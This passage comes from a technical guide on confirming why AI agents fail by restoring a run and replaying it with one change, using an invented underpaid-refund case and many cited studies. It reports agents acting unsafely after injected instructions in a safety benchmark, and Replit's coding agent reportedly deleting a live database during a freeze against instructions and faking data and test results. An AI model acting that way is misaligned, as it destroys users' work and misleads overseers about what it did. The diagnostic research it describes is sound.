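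These repairs don't compensate customers the agent has already underpaid, so the shop also has to review past claims that the agent halved. It needs to repeat the paired test whenever the model changes. For example, an employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini would have gone from a bias towards White names to a smaller bias towards Black names, even if it kept the same instructions.

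## Confirming a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again

An investigation can easily turn up more than one possible cause. Suppose the carrier's feed gave the delivery date as 11 June when the parcel arrived on 16 June, making it look 10 days late instead of 15. That would explain why the agent paid €24 instead of €48. But the policy page in the agent's context also contained the 5% clause for marketplace sellers, the agent had counted the weeks in one short line, and the shop already suspected it of halving claims under names like this customer's. To find out which of these mattered, the investigator changes one of them, lets the agent continue from that point, and sees whether it now pays €48.

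### What a finished run can't show

A finished run shows what accompanied a failure, but not what caused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from its own study of runs from a safety benchmark, whose designers had planted harmful instructions in material that agents read. In 84.9% of the runs where the agent then did something unsafe, the instructions had arrived in a response from an outside service. That share is not a good reason to distrust outside services, because the designers had used service responses in 84.6% of the tasks, and the share would have been much the same if the route made no difference. After adjustment for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02.

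An error in the record may also be real but harmless. In tests of *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving agents' harnesses, researchers planted faults in runs that had succeeded, and only 35.7% of those runs then failed. The failure rate was 44% to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, but 6.7% for faults in the context.

Expert readers don't remove the uncertainty. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents had both gone wrong, and in seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

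Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI reviewers look through 41 studies of agent failures. One reviewer counted 22 studies that changed an agent's history or state partway through a run and let the run continue, while the other counted 13. Far fewer studies restored a complete working state and let the same agent continue from there. The first reviewer counted one and the second counted three. Both reviewers worked from summaries, so the true numbers may differ.

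### The replay procedure

A replay experiment has five steps:

1. Restore the agent and its surroundings to the state they were in just before the suspected fault took effect.
2. Change one thing.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, with the same model and settings, and record whether the result is right. Do this several times.
4. Repeat the whole exercise from the same point with nothing changed. These are the placebo replays.
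5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the change.

As a formula, the effect of a change is

effect(t, c) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, c) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, 0)

- t is the step from which the agent continues.
- c is the change, and 0 stands for no change.
- k is the number of continuations of each kind.
- Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation ends in the right result and 0 if it doesn't.
- Σⱼ adds these values up over all k continuations.

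*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this formula to score AI models that diagnose failed runs. The change is a replacement action. The placebo accounts for the chance that the agent would have recovered on its own and for any effect of the restart.

A failed run can have a substantial chance of succeeding on a second attempt even when nothing is changed. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which failed runs were returned to a checkpoint and the agent tried again. A plain second attempt succeeded in 16% of them. Adding a general instruction to check the work again raised this to 36%, so the instruction accounts for only 20 of those 36 percentage points. Sending the suspect step to a calculator didn't do significantly better than a plain second attempt, even though arithmetic errors were the most common fault.

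The general instruction helped without identifying any particular error, so if the investigator's change adds text to the context, the agent may improve merely because the text makes it pause. In that case, the placebo should be a note of the same length, in the same place, that gives no useful information. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind in its tests of hints about an agent's error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made the correction 78.7% of the time with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo hint and 35.6% with no hint. The correct hint therefore appears to add 43.1 points over no hint, but only 32.4 over the placebo.

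### What to change for each source

| Suspected source | With the change | In the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream inputs | The agent gets the true value, taken from an outside record | The agent gets the value it originally received |
| Reading of documents | The agent gets only the verified passage, or the suspect clause is gone | The agent gets the passages as first delivered |
| Reasoning | A corrected step replaces the suspect one | The original step stays |
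| Training | The case has a different name or other attribute, or another model takes over | The name and the model stay the same |

A corrected reasoning step is the hardest of these to write, because it can easily give the agent more help than intended. *MASIF* (2026) uses a model to write such corrections and instructs the model to fix only the identified error, leave later steps alone and keep the agent's usual style and format.

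Giving the right answer to whoever writes the correction can also affect the result. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) showed the right answer to the model that wrote their corrections, but told it not to use that answer directly. When they withheld the answer, the share of failures repaired fell by six percentage points on medical web searches and by 21 points, from 21.9%, on a set of hard web questions. Most of the repairs on the hard questions may therefore have depended on the model seeing the answer.

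Replacing the model changes many things at once. A newer model may pay the right refund because it is better at arithmetic or checks more records, and neither would show that the old model had learned a bias. Changing the customer's name is a more specific test for that bias.

### The €24 refund

In the refund case, the investigator restores the run to just before step 4, when the order, the delivery date and the policy are in the context but the agent hasn't yet counted the weeks. Every version starts from this point, so they can all share one set of placebo replays. The investigator runs 20 continuations of each version with the payment tool disconnected, and counts a continuation as correct if the agent tries to pay €48. The figures are invented.

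| Change | Right, out of 20 | Success rate | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 2 | 10% | | |
| Delivery date corrected to 16 June | 18 | 90% | +80 | +52 to +90 |
| Marketplace clause removed | 3 | 15% | +5 | −17 to +27 |
| Calculation supplied | 1 | 5% | −5 | −26 to +15 |
| Name changed | 2 | 10% | 0 | −21 to +21 |

The last column gives the range of true effects that are compatible with the counts, using Newcombe's method, which suits small samples.

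Correcting the date raises the success rate from 10% to 90%. If the date made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in less than one in a million experiments. The feed's wrong date therefore caused the wrong payment. In the two placebo replays that succeeded, the agent happened to open the signed proof of delivery and found the true date there.

The differences in the other rows are noise. An agent that is right 10% of the time will get one, two or three of 20 continuations right about 75% of the time. So the change from two to three isn't evidence that removing the marketplace clause mattered, or the change from two to one that the supplied calculation did harm.

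With 20 continuations, the intervals are so wide that removing the clause might still help by as much as 27 points. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes 17 continuations per version, and detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 59. If no row had shown a large effect, the investigator would need more continuations before ruling anything out.

The calculation row also depends on how the investigator prepared it. Ordinary code calculated the refund from the dates in the context, which were 10 days apart. That is one full week, so the refund was €24. If the investigator had instead inserted the sentence "15 days is two full weeks", the agent would probably have paid €48. The reasoning would then have seemed to be at fault, although the sentence helped only because it contained the true delay.

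The name row shows that a different name didn't raise this payment to €48, but this result doesn't rule out bias. Even an unbiased agent would pay €24 while the context indicates a delay of 10 days. The investigator could correct the date first and then vary the name, but that would still test only one claim, and perhaps one the agent had no reason to doubt. The shop still needs the paired test to find out how the agent treats groups of customers.

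### Four methods for automating replay

Researchers have written software that picks a suspected cause, changes it and runs the agent again. These programs differ in what they change and how much evidence they require to confirm a cause.

| Method | What it changes | What counts as confirmation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay, by Shah | A decision, an action, a tool's result, the history or the model | A shift in outcomes whose confidence interval excludes zero | Found the built-in cause in two simulated processes |
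| CausalFlow, by Bonagiri and colleagues | One step, replaced by a model's correction | One success in three different corrections | Repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) |
| REFLECT, by Lin and colleagues | A repair message for the suspected error | The outcome changes from wrong to right | Located errors more accurately than other methods with the same AI auditor, on four sets of runs |
| DoVer, by Ma and colleagues | The plan, or an instruction to another agent | Success in at least two of three continuations | 17.6% to 49.0% of continuations succeeded, depending on the tasks |

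The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods were tested on different failures and with different measures. A repair rate also depends on how fixable the failures are.

**Causal Agent Replay** can have the agent decide again at a chosen step, with nothing else changed. If the outcome often improves, the agent could easily have made a different decision at that step. However, an early step can appear to be the cause only because deciding again there also gives the agent a new chance at every later step. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still makes a detectable difference, since after that step a new decision can no longer fix the run.

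This wouldn't find the fault in the refund case, because with 11 June in the context, the agent pays the wrong amount about 90% of the time, no matter how many times it repeats the decision. The investigator would have to use the software's option to replace the tool's result. Shah also provides a calculation for dividing blame between steps that jointly cause a failure. The method handles uncertainty carefully, but Shah tested it only on simulated processes with a known cause, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

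**CausalFlow** uses a looser test. It tries three proposed corrections on each step in turn and holds the step responsible if any one of them leads to success. If the agent has some randomness, this rule can easily produce false positives. An agent that recovers by itself 10% of the time, like the one in the refund example, will succeed at least once in three attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). If the investigator tests five steps and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one accidental success is 79%.

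CausalFlow doesn't always run the agent again either. For programming tasks, it executes the corrected program, but for web tasks, a model predicts whether the correction would have led to the right answer. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 of these predicted repairs by hand in each of two sets of web tasks. They confirmed 90.9% of those on the hard web questions and lowered the repair rate from 21.9% to 19.9%. On the medical questions, they confirmed 86.2% and lowered the rate from 44.5% to 38.4%.

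REFLECT proposes a faulty step, writes a repair for that specific error, and runs the agent again. It then checks whether the outcome changed and uses that as evidence for its final choice of step. Its gains were largest on runs with structured tool calls. Lin and colleagues ran their placebo controls with slightly more randomness than their main replays, so the two may not be exactly comparable.

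**DoVer** works with teams of agents and can distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a repair that never took effect. One team had to find out when a particular train was due to arrive. DoVer identified the web-browsing agent's failure to find a data file as a possible cause of the team's error, and instructed the agent to open that file. The agent had already opened it once, and when it did so again the team still failed, so the diagnosis was wrong. In another run, DoVer told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page, so the repair was never carried out and the result was inconclusive.

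Such cases were common. Among 99 attempted repairs on one set of research tasks, the replay confirmed 16 diagnoses, partly confirmed five, refuted 21 and left 57 undecided. After Ma and colleagues gave the browsing agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three runs that had been inconclusive. An investigator should therefore check the replay's log before ruling out a suspected cause. If the corrected date never reached the agent, continued underpayment doesn't show whether the feed was at fault.

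Requiring two successes out of three makes a pass by chance less likely. An agent with a 10% chance of recovering on each replay would pass only 2.8% of the time. Ma and colleagues don't report placebo replays, but they did ask the agents to criticise and improve their final answers, which rescued none of 26 failures on the same research tasks. This makes it less likely that DoVer's results come just from giving the agents a second chance, although those agents resumed from the end of the run and not from the suspected step.

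In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on scientific agents. They replaced false claims in an agent's reasoning with verified ones and resumed the run from there, which repaired 65 of 141 failed answers to questions about proteins. Errors were easier to repair when the agent had the right evidence but failed to connect it to the answer (48.5% repaired) than when it had relied on a false fact (36.1%). The software could try other combinations of claims after a failure, and a single success was enough to confirm a cause, so some of these confirmations may be due to luck.

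### Randomness and incomplete snapshots

Setting a commercial model's randomness to zero doesn't make its answers repeatable, Shah notes, because tiny rounding differences depend on which other requests the provider's computers are processing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same seed (a number meant to fix the random choices), and none of four comparisons matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. An investigator using a hosted model can therefore compare success rates but can't expect to reproduce a run word for word.

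Sometimes the success rates don't give a clear answer either. *Before the Fall* used replay on 25 failed runs by small models doing office tasks such as refunds and calendar bookings. It located the point of failure in 13 runs. In another five, the agent failed even when replayed from the beginning, and in the other seven, the results were too unstable to identify it.

The agent's environment can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment, and made some tool calls fail at random. They then saved 24 states of the environment, restored each one and compared what happened next with the live run.

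The restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones. But computers usually take "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the snapshots didn't include the live run's position in it, so different tool calls failed after the restart. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states matched the live run.

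Comparing several restored copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, because all five resumed from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 states. An investigator needs to compare the restored run with the original record. Canale and Soulis, for example, repeat every recorded action from the start and confirm that each response exactly matches the record before they change anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published measurement of this kind for any of the four methods.

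It isn't known how much this matters for real agents. The program in the experiment retried failed calls until they worked, so it reached the same final result in every state despite the differences along the way. A language model that sees an error message may instead give up or guess.

### Actions that can't be undone

A replay of the refund case must not pay the customer again, so the investigator needs to replace the payment tool with a substitute that records the amount and returns the usual confirmation. Shah uses substitute tools in every demonstration and leaves tools with real effects out of scope.

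Lookups are safer, but the recorded responses may not cover all of them. If the agent repeats a request from the original run, the substitute can return the recorded response. After a correction, though, the agent may request something new, such as the proof of delivery. Returning an error message would introduce a fault that the original run didn't have, so it is better to connect the agent to a copy of the order database as it stood on the day of the decision.

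The correction also has to be consistent across the copied systems. If the investigator changes the delivery date in the context but leaves 11 June in the copy of the carrier's feed, an agent that looks the date up again will get the old value. Its wrong payment would then seem to rule out the feed as the cause.

### A repaired history in a damaged world

Correcting an agent's message history does not undo what its error did to other systems. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested letting an agent carry on after only the history was corrected, using 319 saved states in which an agent had already entered a wrong value in a grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 started each continuation with the wrong value still in the grid, and the researchers measured how many of the next few entries were right.

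| What the history contained | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The error as it happened | 50% |
| The error and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The error and a note identifying it and giving the right value | 66% |
| A false record of the agent entering the right value | 44% |

The false record led to worse results than no repair, even though it contained the right value. The new agent may have taken the entry for finished work and moved on. That can't be the whole explanation, because more of the loss came from other entries than from the falsified one. Most continuations also reached their step limit, which may have affected the size of the differences.

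In a second experiment, an agent had changed a database and received a confirmation. In some runs, the researchers then secretly undid the change but kept the agent's history the same. With the change undone, agents completed 28% of the tasks when their history contained the confirmation and 45% when an error message replaced it. With the change still there, they completed 49% with the confirmation and 38% with the error message. The two messages differed in wording as well as accuracy, so the wording may account for part of the effect.

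For the refund, the investigator has to restore both the history and the copied account to the same point before the error. If the investigator only edits the history to record a payment of €48, while the copied account still contains a payment of €24, the agent may close the case even though the customer's total is still wrong. That result would show how the agent handles a false record, but not what caused the original mistake.

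### When replay is impossible

The investigator may be unable to rerun the agent under the original conditions because the provider has retired the model, the logs are incomplete, or a connected system has no test copy. The investigator can still run a weaker test, but what it can establish depends on which parts of the original setup are still available.

If the exact context and the model are available but the tools aren't, the investigator can repeat **a single decision**. The investigator runs the model on the saved context many times with the false date and many times with the true one, then compares the amounts it proposes to pay. For a refund, this is nearly as good as a full replay because the payment follows almost directly from the decision. In a long task, it can't show whether the agent would have recovered from the error later.

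If the context is incomplete, the agent can work through a reconstructed case from the beginning, with the true date in half the attempts and the false date in the other half. A clear difference in results between the two halves shows that a wrong date can lead to a €24 payment. It doesn't prove that the date did so in the original run, since something missing from the reconstruction may have contributed. Using a different model weakens the evidence further, because that model may have handled the original claim correctly.

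When the agent can't be run again, the shop may be able to compare past claims instead. It can look at otherwise similar claims for which the carrier's date was right and see whether the agent paid those correctly. The diagnosis also gains support if the underpayments began on the day the carrier changed its software and stopped on the day it repaired the feed. But the shop may have changed its policy page or the agent's instructions at the same time, so it has to check those dates too.

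A model's prediction of how the run would have gone is weaker evidence than any of these tests. An investigator who has only a prediction should describe the cause as suspected and name the experiment that would confirm it.

The shop can replay later failures if it has its provider save enough at each step to restart the run from there. The logs that Zhang and colleagues published contained the agents' messages but not the state of their tools, so Ma and colleagues couldn't replay those runs and had to collect new failures. They also had to add or adapt a way to save and restore runs in both agent systems they used, which they report took considerable engineering work.

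## Failures with more than one source

In the refund case, changing one thing at a time revealed the cause, because correcting the carrier's date was enough to make the agent pay €48. When two faults contribute to a failure, the same test may identify only one of them, or neither.

### Three patterns

In these invented variations on the refund case, the shop owes the customer €48 and the agent pays €24.

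**One fault triggers another.** The carrier's feed returns no delivery date, and the agent invents one, 11 June. An investigator who works backwards from the payment finds the invented date first and may stop there, while the feed keeps omitting dates. An investigator who starts with the feed may repair it without fixing the agent, which will invent something else when another input is missing.

**Both faults are necessary for the error.** The feed gives 11 June instead of 16 June. The agent's instructions require it to compare the date with the proof of delivery, but it skips this step. Correcting either fault prevents the error and produces €48, so whichever one the investigator tests first looks like the whole cause.

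**Either fault alone causes the error.** The feed gives the wrong date, 11 June, and the agent counts any delay of more than a week as one full week. That count happens to be right for a delay of 10 days, so only the date looks wrong. If the investigator corrects only the date, the delay becomes 15 days, but the agent still counts one week instead of two and pays €24. If the investigator corrects only the counting, the agent still pays €24, because 10 days contain one full week. An investigator who tests one correction at a time would therefore wrongly rule out both faults and find no decisive step, because no single correction makes the run succeed.

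| Pattern | First fault corrected | Second fault corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault triggers another | €48 | €48 | €48 |
| Both faults are necessary | €48 | €48 | €48 |
| Either fault is enough | €24 | €24 | €48 |

The investigator can't tell from the amounts whether one fault triggered the other or the two were independent and both necessary. To find out, they have to read the log of the replay with the corrected feed. If the feed's fault triggered the agent's, the agent no longer invents a date. If the faults are independent, the agent still skips the comparison, but the run succeeds.

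### Testing combinations

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured how often single corrections miss a cause. Sharma planted known faults in simulated payment cases, where messages between financial systems could arrive late, twice or not at all. Repairing the messages one at a time identified a planted cause in all 169 cases with one harmful fault and all 126 cases where two faults were both necessary, but in none of the 70 where either fault alone was enough to cause the loss. Searching for the smallest set of messages that removed the loss when repaired together worked in every case.

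The programs that handled the payments followed fixed rules and contained no language model, so one replay was enough to answer each question. An agent whose behavior varies between attempts requires many replays. With two suspected faults, the investigator needs four versions of the run: one with no correction, one with each correction, and one with both. At 20 replays per version, that is 80 replays. Five suspected faults would require 16 versions and 320 replays just to cover the uncorrected run, every single correction and every pair. It therefore makes sense to test single corrections first, continue through the list even after one succeeds, and test pairs if none does.

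In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used a map of which messages influenced which others to reduce the number of tests. They corrupted messages within a team of four agents and then restored the originals, singly and in pairs. On 24 arithmetic tasks, their method found every smallest set of corrections that worked, averaging 10 model calls per task, compared with 21 for an exhaustive search. Restoring only one message at a time missed every case that needed two corrections.

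The method needs a correct replacement for each message and a complete map. Hiding 10% of the map's links in a set of simulated workflows reduced the share of cases with a fully correct answer from 100% to 55%. The method also skips pairs in which one message depends on the other, so it doesn't cover faults that trigger other faults.

The term "AND" has two meanings in this research. Li, Song and colleagues use it for failures that either fault can cause alone, so both faults must be repaired. Shah uses it for failures that occur only when both faults are present, so repairing either one is enough.

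It is uncertain how often real failures have several sources. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, independent fault that contributed to the outcome in 34 of 95 failed runs. An AI model made these judgements by reading the runs, and nobody compared them with human labels or tested them by replaying the runs.

Their most solid example came from a simple text search of the runs that Zhang and colleagues published, which include 58 by Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by an orchestrator. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of the 25, the published label names an agent other than the orchestrator as the one at fault. Those agents may well have made mistakes, but correcting the mistakes would not necessarily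 have prevented the filter from ending the run.

### Finding a fault after the agent has moved on

A fault can also be hard to locate because it changes everything the agent does next. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, studied this with AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark built on questions that take several searches to answer. They planted a fault at a chosen search and let the agent continue, writing its own later queries. If the final answer was wrong, they checked whether four methods could name the search with the planted fault:

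- A **coverage check** blames the earliest search whose results lack the words of the correct final answer.
- An **AI judge** reads the run and picks a search.
- **Repair with later searches kept** repeats one search on clean documents, leaves all the other results alone and has the model answer again.
- **Repair with later searches redone** makes the same correction but lets the agent continue from there.

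All four methods received or used the correct answer. An investigator often has it too, but a monitor watching live runs would not.

In the first experiment, the researchers planted fairly visible faults: empty results, irrelevant documents, and false or outdated claims. They planted these only in runs where Claude Haiku 4.5 had succeeded in answering a question that needed three searches. In the second experiment, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, they changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. The table gives the share of failed runs in which each method identified the right search.

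| Fault and its position | Coverage check | AI judge | Repair, later searches kept | Repair, later searches redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fault, search 1 (43 runs) | 91% | 26% | 51% | Not tested |
| Visible fault, search 2 (36 runs) | 0% | 25% | 25% | Not tested |
| Visible fault, search 3 (21 runs) | 0% | 43% | 48% | Not tested |
| Changed fact, search 1 (91 runs) | 100% | 43% | 88% | 92% |
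| Changed fact, search 2 (51 runs) | 0% | 49% | 59% | 14% |
| Changed fact, search 3 (35 runs) | 0% | 57% | Not tested | Not tested |

The coverage check flagged the first search in 96 of the 100 runs with visible faults, wherever the fault was, so its high score on first-search faults doesn't show that it can locate faults. The first search for a multi-step question rarely returns the final answer, so it nearly always fails the check. A rule that always flagged search 1 would have scored 100% on the first row and 0% on the next two. Anyone choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore test it on faults planted late in a run.

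Redoing the later searches probably scored only 14% for a related reason. This method tried repairing search 1 first and stopped as soon as a repair led to the right answer. When the agent continued from a repaired search 1, it also repeated search 2 on a document collection that was still clean. This could remove the planted fault, and the method then blamed search 1. Shah's replay method has to guard against the same problem.

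In one run, the agent had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. It originally found Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent finally answered that the documents didn't give the president's name. The coverage check and the repair that redid the later searches both identified search 1 as the source of the error, and the AI judge identified search 3. Only the repair that kept the later searches correctly identified search 2.

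The corrupted fact appeared in a later query in only 19 of the 301 cases where the agent made one, so searching the log for the wrong name would usually not reveal how the error spread. Many runs recovered. With visible faults, the agent answered correctly 82% to 84% of the time. With a corrupted fact, it answered correctly in about 70% of cases when the fault was at search 1 or 2, and in 27% when it was at search 3, which left fewer chances to recover.

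The study had no placebo replays, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the planted fault. The failures at each position also came from largely different questions, so the differences between rows aren't purely an effect of depth. In the second experiment, the repair methods could try only two searches and never reached the third. At search 2, the gap between 59% for repair and 49% for the AI judge could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

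### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At 99% reliability per step, that gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%, over 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

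H = ln s / ln p

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so removing nine-tenths of the errors lets the agent work about ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Agents often recover, which makes 37% too pessimistic, but the figure is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely.

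Sinha and colleagues tested for that effect with a task that required no planning. They gave the models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. These models answered without writing out any reasoning.

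The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each new answer by whether the model had added correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long, correct history, but errors in it still affected them.

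Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them focus on the task instead of continuing the pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have protected them. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, while showing them only the most recent turns helped. The task is artificial, and in longer assignments an agent may need information from the earlier turns.

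*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in simulated household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Difficult tasks could explain most of that gap, because they cause both more failed actions and more failed runs. The researchers therefore stopped runs partway and inserted either failed actions or neutral text of the same length. The failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did.

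Those inserted actions had changed nothing in the simulated house. When an error has altered another system, though, removing the error from the agent's history can do harm. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues found this when they gave agents a history that falsely showed a correct entry.

### Building on faulty work

An agent can also inherit faults from its own earlier work. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 sequences of related bugs, usually three per sequence, from 54 Python projects. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tried to fix the bugs under two conditions. In one, the code already contained the official fixes for all earlier bugs in the sequence. In the other, it contained the agent's own earlier fixes.

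The average success rate was 58.9% with the official fixes and 36.5% with the agents' own. Letting agents keep the conversation from earlier bugs barely changed the second figure (36.9%). The results for GPT-5.5 show where the loss occurred:

| Starting code | First bug fixed | Second bug fixed | Third bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

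Both conditions start from the same code on the first bug, and their results are nearly equal. The later bugs were no harder than the first when official fixes were in place, so the decline in the second row must come mainly from the inherited code.

Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Among the failures they could trace to a single shared file, the earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. Yet the most common visible result was that the later fix broke code that had worked before. An investigator who examined only the later fix would blame the wrong session. The original error was in an earlier session by the same agent, and the later session inherited the faulty code as an upstream input.

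Some of the 318 cases may be due to chance, because an agent can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on another. Some tests also check for features missing from the bug reports, so the earlier fix wasn't always at fault. The researchers kept only sequences in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs when it started from correct code.

### Dividing the credit between repairs

Suppose the feed omits the delivery date and the agent never opens the proof of delivery that the customer attached. The shop replays a sample of claims with each repair and with both. These figures are invented:

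| Repair | Replays that fail | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | |
| Restore the missing date | 10% | 80 points |
| Make the agent check the customer's proof | 20% | 70 points |
| Both | 5% | 85 points |

The separate effects add up to 150 points, although only 90 points of failure existed. They overlap because either repair alone would have prevented most of these failures. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the joint effect of 85 points into shares that add up correctly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the formula

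φᵢ = (1/N!) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

where N is the number of repairs and v(S) is the number of points that a set of repairs S removes. The sum runs over every possible order of making the repairs, and S contains those that come before repair i. With two repairs, there are two orders:

| Order | Added by the date | Added by the proof check |
|---|---|---|
| Date first | 80 | 85 − 80 = 5 |
| Proof check first | 85 − 70 = 15 | 70 |
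| Average (Shapley share) | 47.5 | 37.5 |

Neither share equals the effect of a repair the shop could make. If the shop can make only one repair, it should compare the 80 points removed by restoring the date alone with the 70 removed by the proof check alone. If the carrier has already restored the date, the proof check will remove another five points, not 37.5. Cost and speed also matter. If the carrier needs six months to restore the date and the shop can add the proof check to the agent's instructions today, the proof check should come first even though its share is smaller.

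Shapley values can also be the same in opposite situations. Suppose two repairs together remove 80 points. Each repair gets a share of 40 whether either one alone removes all 80 or neither removes anything alone. A shop that made only one repair would solve the whole problem in the first situation but nothing in the second. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) discusses this inability to separate overlapping causes from causes that work only together.

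The shares even depend on which repairs the shop lists. Suppose it adds a third option, having staff check the proof, which works exactly as well as the agent's check and adds nothing to it. The date's share falls to ⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 15 ≈ 36.7 points, although restoring the date still removes 80. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with duplicate variables in a predictive model. The staff check gets a share of about 24.2 points, even though it adds nothing once the agent checks the proof. *MinShap* (2026) warns that redundant factors can get positive shares in this way.

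Shapley shares are better for dividing a bill, such as when the shop and the carrier agree to split the compensation. They at least avoid charging twice for the same damage. In one of Shah's simulations, a failure required two bad steps, and their shares were 0.44 and 0.45. These add up to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91, while the steps' separate effects added up to more than the total.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

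In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. Public accounts make it possible to separate what happened from the agent's explanation:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | Lemkin's account; Replit's chief executive apologised |
| Lemkin had told it not to change code without permission | Lemkin's account |
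| The agent also produced fake data and false test results | Reports based largely on Lemkin's account |
| Empty query results made the agent "panic" | The agent's own answer when questioned |

The first two claims appear in the AI Incident Database's copy of The Register's article *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported the apology. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page still qualifies both the deletion and the fake data with "reportedly".

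The claim about empty queries comes from the agent's own explanation after the event, which Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission". Because a question like that encourages a confession, empty results are only a suspected cause.

If the empty query results did play a part, one fault may have triggered another. The query may have wrongly returned nothing, which would be a silent failure upstream, or the result may have been correct and the agent misread it as a sign that the database was broken. The log of queries and responses just before the deletion could show which happened. To test whether the empty results mattered at all, an investigator could restore a copy of the database and replay the run with and without them.

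Even without that answer, the deletion required at least two things to happen. The agent issued a destructive command, and the surrounding system carried it out on live data during a freeze. Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent's reason for trying. It would not have stopped the agent from inventing data or test results. That problem needs its own investigation and repair.

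## How well AI models diagnose failed runs

Reading logs and replaying runs take time, so an investigator may instead give the record of a failed run to an AI model and ask what went wrong. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. On a common test, the best recent judges find the faulty step in about half of short runs and two-fifths of long ones. Few tests measure how well judges identify which of the four sources was responsible.

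### Two scores

In the usual test, a judge reads a failed run and names the step that made it fail. **Step accuracy** is the share of runs in which the judge names the same step as the label. **Agent accuracy** is the share in which the step it names belongs to the right agent. Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because one agent may take many of the steps. If a browsing agent makes the mistake at step 9 and the judge blames that agent's step 3, the judge has the right agent but would send the investigator to the wrong step. For an agent that works alone, like the shop's refund agent, only step accuracy is informative.

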